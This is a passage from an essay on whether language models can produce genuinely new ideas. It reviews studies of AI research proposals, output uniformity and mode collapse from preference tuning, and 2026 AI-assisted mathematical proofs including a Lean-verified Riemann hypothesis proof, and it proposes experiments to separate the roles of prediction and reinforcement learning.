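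Models look weaker when they have to choose their own problems. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models, most of them small, read the literature up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with human papers published in 2026. They mainly measured how much the problems, motivations, methods and plans in the human papers also appeared in the proposals. On average, the models' proposals matched the human papers 18% as much as the human papers matched one another.

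A low match could, however, be a sign of originality, because an idea that nobody else has will match nothing. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers rated it lowest. The same problem affects *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which reports that AI-generated ideas contained 28.5% of the following year's new keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same earlier work. *HindSight* (2026) reports that the ideas a language model rated as most novel were the least likely to resemble later papers, which could be because they were bad or because they were ahead of their time.

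To test whether models' unusual proposals were weak or visionary, Zhong and colleagues gave 192 documents, half of them proposals and half human papers, to eleven reviewers who did not know the source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the papers' chance of success at 71 and the proposals' at 50. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47, while those that resembled one scored 54, so most of the unusual proposals were probably weak rather than visionary. The gap between people and models is partly due to the comparison, because published papers usually describe ideas that have already worked. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers for the value of their contribution (64 against 54), but not for their chance of success.

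In a smaller test, reported in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), one expert compared 30 ideas that a model had written on request with 30 ideas already known to be novel. The expert did not know which were which, and judged none of the model's ideas novel. One expert's view of ideas from a single simple prompt is weak evidence about what models can do with search and testing, but it suggests that simply asking a model for a novel idea rarely produces one.

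### How alike the outputs are

A good idea may add little if everyone who asks receives the same one. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that help from AI could improve people's individual stories while making them more similar to one another, a result cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Claude also repeated itself in the 2024 study of research ideas. Only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the earlier titles with an instruction not to repeat them.

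In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of sameness in model output, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed just two main groups, in which time was either a river or a weaver. They also measured similarity with software that turns each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Unrelated answers score about 0.1 and identical ones score 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was usually above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers.

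Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the work with 15 newer models and got almost the same average, 0.805, but they dispute what it means. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score fairly high even if one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. So the sameness is real, but much smaller than it looks when the answers are compared with unrelated ones.

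The claim about two groups also fails, because 80.5% of the newer models' answers used the river and the rest were spread over three dozen other images. Time was also one of the least varied of twelve topics. Still, using a river in four answers out of five shows little variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim otherwise. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds similar uniformity across languages.

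Neither study of metaphors compares the models with people. The river is one of the oldest human images of time, and if four people in five would also choose it, the models are imitating people correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Zhong and colleagues compared research ideas from models with those in human papers. Their measure of variety is 100% if no proposal shares a problem, motivation, method or plan with its nearest neighbours, and 0% if each shares all of them. The human papers scored between 84% and 88% in the four fields studied. When the researchers told Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only which field to work in, its proposals scored between 13% and 19%. K2 Horizon, the most varied model in these conditions, scored between 38% and 66%.

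Most of that gap closed when each run received a different topic. K2 Horizon then scored between 77% and 83%, close to the human level. People's ideas vary in this way without assigned topics because no two researchers have read the same papers or worked on the same problems. A model that starts from the same prompt every time lacks these differences, and an assigned topic supplies some of them. The random letters in the sibling task may have worked similarly. But more variety does not guarantee better ideas, and Zhong and colleagues found that topics did little to bring the proposals closer to what people went on to publish.

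### Whether prediction or tuning causes the sameness

If next-token prediction worked perfectly, it would reproduce the variety of human writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that real models' output can be less or more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, depending on the model and the text. Further training by prediction brought the variety of their output closer to that of the text, whether it had been too low or too high. So prediction has no built-in tendency towards sameness, although an imperfectly trained model can still produce too little variety.

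Preference tuning, which is reinforcement learning from people's ratings, does have such a tendency. The same paper cites evidence that raters prefer answers that the base model finds more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Preference tuning usually rewards a model for high ratings and penalizes it for moving away from the base model. If *π*<sub>0</sub> is the base model's distribution, *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best possible tuned model is

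$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that all the answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of *α* log *π*<sub>0</sub> for typical ones. The formula then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the formula for temperature, with a temperature of 1/(1 + *α*/*β*) applied to whole answers. Suppose the base model's answers compare time to a river 40% of the time, to a thief 20%, and to each of four other images 10%. The tuned model's answers use the river 67% of the time if *α* equals *β*, and 93% if *α* is three times *β*. Raters with a mild preference for the familiar can therefore make a varied model repetitive, although nobody rated the other images as wrong.

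Comparisons of real models mostly agree with this account. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base models and their official tuned versions. The tuned models' stories were much less varied in content, and those from larger tuned models were generally less varied than those from smaller ones. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also reports less variety in several tuned models. It attributes part of the loss to training models to follow instructions and a further part to preference tuning.

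Raising the temperature can't easily restore the variety lost in tuning. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuning can make a model's first choice more than a million times as probable as its second. At a temperature of 2, the highest that the companies' interfaces allow, the first choice would still be about 1,100 times as probable. Making the two comparable would take a temperature near 17. The same models could still describe the correct spread of answers when asked, so tuning had changed their output more than the information they had learned.

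*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), by contrast, found no statistically significant increase in the difference between models' style and that of human writing after tuning, in four pairs of base and tuned models. However, the average difference rose from 6.9 to 33.3 on the paper's scale, and in one pair it rose almost thirteenfold. With only four pairs and such uneven results, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured only style, and a model can have a distinctive style while varying its ideas.

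Prediction and tuning therefore seem to cause different problems. A model trained on next-token prediction can copy when it has seen too few examples to learn the underlying pattern, and can lose rare outputs that depend on many details at once. Preference tuning makes a model repeat its most typical answers. Dull output from a commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone can do, because the base model may have been much more varied. But nobody has shown that the extra variety of base models includes many good new ideas, since the story comparisons counted different kinds of content and did not test whether it was original.

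### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these studies combines a base model, searchable training text, a comparison with humans and a real test of each idea. An experiment with all four could distinguish between the views.

Researchers would train a model on text that ends on a known date, and keep both the base model and a tuned version. Both versions and a group of human experts would then propose solutions to the same problems, each of which has a reliable way to check solutions. Each model and each expert would submit the same number of ideas, so that nobody compares a model's best idea out of thousands with a person's only one. The researchers would search the training text for each idea and for its parts, and test a random sample of the ideas, including those that look unpromising.

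As a control, a simple program would recombine parts of the model's ideas at random. If the averaging view is right, the model's new combinations should succeed no more often than these random ones. If models only pool knowledge, they should outscore the typical expert, but their successful ideas should already be in the training text. If models can recombine knowledge with insight, their ideas that are absent from the text should succeed more often than the random combinations. If the base model passes this last test as well as the tuned one, training on prediction is enough to produce such ideas.

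The experiment would have to be large, because most new ideas fail. If 10% of the model's new ideas and 5% of the random combinations succeeded, researchers would need about 435 ideas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. At 103 hours per idea, as in the 2025 study, people would need about 90,000 hours to carry out all 870. Coding agents make this more realistic. A full run with Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* cost $282 on average, so 870 runs would cost about $245,000.

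## What AI-made mathematical discoveries show

In February 2025 the researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cares about and, despite all the facts they had memorized, had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Another researcher, Abram Demski, thought this might be wrong. The two asked readers for examples of useful scientific or mathematical insights that a model had produced and that nobody seemed to have written down before.

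Demski began with a second-hand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change, which fixed the problem. The chemist then searched for the idea online and couldn't find it. Demski rightly drew only a weak conclusion from this, because one person's search can't establish that an idea is new.

Most of the readers' examples were also doubtful. An immunologist had praised a treatment idea from OpenAI's model o1-pro, but nobody in the discussion could point to a test of it. Google's AI co-scientist had offered five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, one of which matched a laboratory's unpublished result. But another reader reported that the laboratory had already published a related finding and given it to the system.

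FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, was a stronger case. Its language model wrote millions of programs, and an evolutionary search built on the best ones, much as AlphaEvolve later did. The task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. A few of the programs found a record set of 512 points. One objection was that the language model was only part of a larger search.

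Readers also discussed a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Language models suggested a conjecture for the paper and, without seeing the human proof, found a neater one. They also wrote many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians picked out the good one. The reader who brought up the paper pointed out that mathematicians also think of many half-formed ideas and reject most of them. This reader argued that if a model proposes ideas and a person selects among them, the two share the insight. The reader added that giving people all the credit until models can do everything alone would make the eventual change look sudden. Wyeth was largely unconvinced, partly because people seemed to have proved the result first.

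Wyeth did set a clear standard. A model would pass by proving any open conjecture in mathematics that nobody had made up for the test.

### Open problems fall

In October 2025 Uijeong Jang and Ernest Ryu used GPT-5 in ChatGPT to settle a question about a procedure that Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983. The procedure searches for the lowest value of a function by moving downhill with some momentum. Mathematicians knew that it gets closer and closer to the lowest value, but not whether it settles on a single point when many points share that value. The proof shows that it does. Ryu and the model shared the work, with Ryu discarding the model's many wrong arguments and deciding which of the promising ones to pursue.

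In 2026 such results became common. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. By August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. That conjecture was on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. Results before the most famous ones had already met Wyeth's own standard for showing that models could make discoveries.

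### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Those results concern the zeta function, which for any number *s* above 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The sum runs over all whole numbers and the product over all primes, so the function contains information about how the primes are distributed. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be drawn as points on a plane. The zeros of the extended function, the points where it equals zero, determine how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from a smooth estimate. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

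If no zero has a real part above some number *θ*, the error in the estimate grows no faster than about *x<sup>θ</sup>*, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes up to 10<sup>24</sup>. At that point, the main factor in the bound on the error is 10<sup>21</sup> if *θ* is 7/8, but only 10<sup>12</sup> if *θ* is 1/2.

Until 2026, mathematicians could not establish any *θ* below 1. As Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains, they could exclude zeros only from a margin at the edge of the strip, and the margin narrowed as the imaginary part increased.

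Claude made a smaller advance in August 2026, with hardly any mathematical guidance. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), an employee who is not a mathematician, Jarred Sumner, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. In its first session, Claude proposed about 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself and downloaded 54 papers. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved a new bound on the share of zeros that lie on Riemann's line. Anthropic describes the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

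### The quasi-Riemann proof

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. One proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8, and another proves a weaker limit of 11/12 by a different method. Such a fixed limit is called a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

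According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most attempts used a single prompt, and each solution took three hours' worth of computing on average. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so the model produced a publishable family for fewer than one problem in ten.

The prompt included an instruction to give a full solution even if the problem was "open". This makes sense for a system that learned from human text, in which open problems usually remain unsolved.

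The quasi-Riemann work was one of the few exceptions to the single-prompt procedure, so people may have steered it more than the other results. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that the work drew on earlier techniques by the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, and that people edited the text of the 11/12 proof to make it easier to read.

### The proof by Alpöge and Claude

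Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, along with a generalized version that covers a wider family of functions. His four-page note describes who supplied what. The blogger thezvi reproduces long extracts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 50 times, there are at most 20 solutions.

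Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the new proof needed a substitute. Alpöge had a plan for combining two very different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then guided the work to a similar situation in the full problem. This led to a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repeated zero.

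Claude then suggested that, for a count of the primes up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, which is 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that Claude had tens of ideas of this sort and "far outpaced" him near the end.

It is not entirely clear which ideas came from Alpöge and which came from Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, but Alpöge writes that the earlier ideas "led us" to consider chains, which could mean that he and Claude thought of them together. His timeline also starts with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October of a result based on Stepanov's approach, so one of the starting points may have come from another company's model.

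Alpöge is also an imperfect source. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz gives Alpöge more of the credit. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he says Alpöge seems to have played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compares the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

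There is no such uncertainty about whether the proof is correct. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib. Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

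### Whether the ideas were new

Almost every mathematician already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so if anything in the work is original, it is the argument.

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, sees a sharp contrast between the two autumn proofs. In a Hindustan Times report, he says the quasi-Riemann proof uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression is that the proof by Alpöge and Claude has "completely different ingredients".

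Keating's description of the quasi-Riemann proof fits what Boden calls combinational creativity. The proof also resembles Don Swanson's fish-oil proposal, because the model itself had to select which known parts to combine.

His view of the second proof was a first impression, and other experts were more cautious. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was deep new theory and how much was existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was.

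That began to change within days. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of only 76,000 lines. It keeps the original's five main theorems, so nearly all of the original length was unnecessary.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large themselves. This is a powerful constraint. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2<sup>50</sup> but smaller than it can only be zero. Stepanov's polynomial is similar because it must have many repeated zeros without having a high degree.

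All of the subjects in Rubinstein's account date from the nineteenth century. Mathematicians had known about Stepanov's proof for more than 50 years without finding a way to carry it over to whole numbers. On present evidence, the new proof seems to connect existing parts of mathematics in a new and very difficult way. In March 2026, Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked, and such a connection seems to have been enough.

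This doesn't rule out transformational creativity, since almost any proof looks like recombination when its ingredients are listed. If the method solved other problems, that would be better evidence of new theory. A possible early example came on 29 November, when the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. Maynard's question will probably take years to answer, because mathematicians have to learn the method before they can see what else it can do.

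On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, his former thesis adviser, called the draft of more than 900 pages credible and without major gaps, though Masullo considers it unfit for submission. If Masullo succeeds, a proof was within human reach in 2026. The other proof would still be just as original, because Masullo takes a completely different approach.

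### Whether discovery has sped up

Famous proofs are a biased sample because companies choose which problems to attempt and announce their successes. In an August 2026 note, METR instead looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery, using January 2026 as the point when AI would probably begin to have a visible effect.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
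| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points gained a year | no faster |
| Best exponent for matrix multiplication | 2.3713 in 2024 | no change by August |

METR concludes that the discovery of security flaws has accelerated sharply and that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated too. It found no clear acceleration in optimization, which includes making programs faster and files smaller. The evidence for mathematics was weak in August, because a count of papers does not measure discoveries. On five well-known lists of open problems, METR found only three solved with AI's help in 2026.

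Events this autumn have made part of this out of date. The Riemann hypothesis is on three of those five lists. The exponent in the last row of the table measures how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by about 0.0024 in total. In October, one of OpenAI's manuscripts lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined, although the new method is not yet practical.

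METR suggests several reasons why some fields have moved faster than others. People may have spent more on running models in those fields, the problems may suit models better, or companies may be keeping some discoveries secret. Fast progress may require answers that a computer can check easily, but that does not seem to be enough. A computer can easily time a program or measure a compressed file, and METR saw no acceleration there.

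### How much of this came from prediction

The 2026 proofs meet the super-strong standard. The systems gave correct answers to these questions that no contributor to their training text had given. Today's AI systems can therefore do more than return an average of what people wrote.

Prediction alone might still be unable to produce ideas that no human contributor had. These systems also went through reinforcement learning and ran long searches. A proof checker verified the Riemann proof and many of the others, and people helped. Any of these could have supplied what prediction lacked.

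Human guidance is the easiest factor to separate out, because the amount varied widely. Alpöge chose the strategy for the Riemann proof, whereas most of OpenAI's other results came from a standard prompt, and Sumner gave Claude no mathematical direction. So models can make discoveries without an expert steering them. METR warns that even when the prompt is generic, expertise may have gone into choosing the problems, training the model and checking the answers. The warning is fair, but someone who picks a well-known problem from a list does not supply the idea that solves it.

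Search clearly mattered to these discoveries. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August show how many a model may discard before it finds one that works. A proof checker makes such a search worthwhile, though it does not provide the ideas.

Reinforcement learning's contribution is the hardest to judge. METR cites Dwarkesh Patel's remark in April 2025 that models had memorized nearly every known fact and had not made "a single new discovery". METR suggests that models may have made discoveries since then because developers moved from training them on human text to training them against results that a computer can check. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Models had already read most of the relevant mathematics by early 2025, so reading more of it probably doesn't account for the change. But developers also built larger models and let them work for much longer on each problem, so the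 timing doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Training on prediction may have supplied most of the ideas. Yue and colleagues found that base models could already solve many hard problems if they had enough attempts, and that reinforcement learning mainly helped them reach the solutions more reliably. If the same is true of open problems, the base models behind the 2026 discoveries already gave the crucial steps a small but useful probability. If not, reinforcement learning created something that the human text did not contain. The published proofs fit both accounts, so they can't show which is correct.

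### A test of prediction alone

The most direct test would repeat OpenAI's experiment without the reinforcement learning. OpenAI could take the problems its model solved, give them to the base model that it was trained from, allow many attempts, and check every proof in Lean. A base model may not follow instructions, so each attempt could start from the title and opening lines of a paper announcing a solution.

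The important result would be how many attempts a base model needs to solve a problem. If it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, a company can afford the search, and a success would show that training on prediction had already made the solution practical to find. If it would need a trillion attempts, crediting prediction with the idea would be misleading.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because a base model might have the crucial idea but make a mistake elsewhere in a long proof. Researchers could test the idea separately by writing out the argument up to the point where it needs the length of the chain of theta lifts, then measuring how much probability the base model gives to √*X*. This is the same approach as with the unfinished record of Venus.

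A single success of this kind would prove little, since a model could favour √*X* just because square roots are common in number theory. Alpöge himself asks what else the length could have been. Researchers would need to test the model on many crucial steps from many proofs, each paired with a wrong alternative that experts find equally plausible. With 100 pairs, a model choosing at random would have only about a 3% chance of preferring the right step at least 60 times.

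In all these tests, the training text has to end before the discovery. Each base model behind the 2026 proofs meets this condition for the proofs it helped produce, but later models will have been trained on those proofs. To test discoveries that changed the concepts of a science, researchers can use the models trained only on old text. For example, they could test whether GPT-1900 can come up with the equivalence principle. But these models were trained on so little text that a failure would be weak evidence that text prediction can't lead to such discoveries.

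A cut-off in the recent past avoids that problem. A base model trained on everything up to 2020 would have trillions of tokens to learn from, and researchers could test it on several years of later discoveries in every field. It is hard to write the questions without giving away the answers. For example, a question about how gravity is related to acceleration already contains the connection that Einstein had to find. To keep the test fair, people who do not know the later discovery should write the prompts and include only what scientists knew and wondered about at the time.
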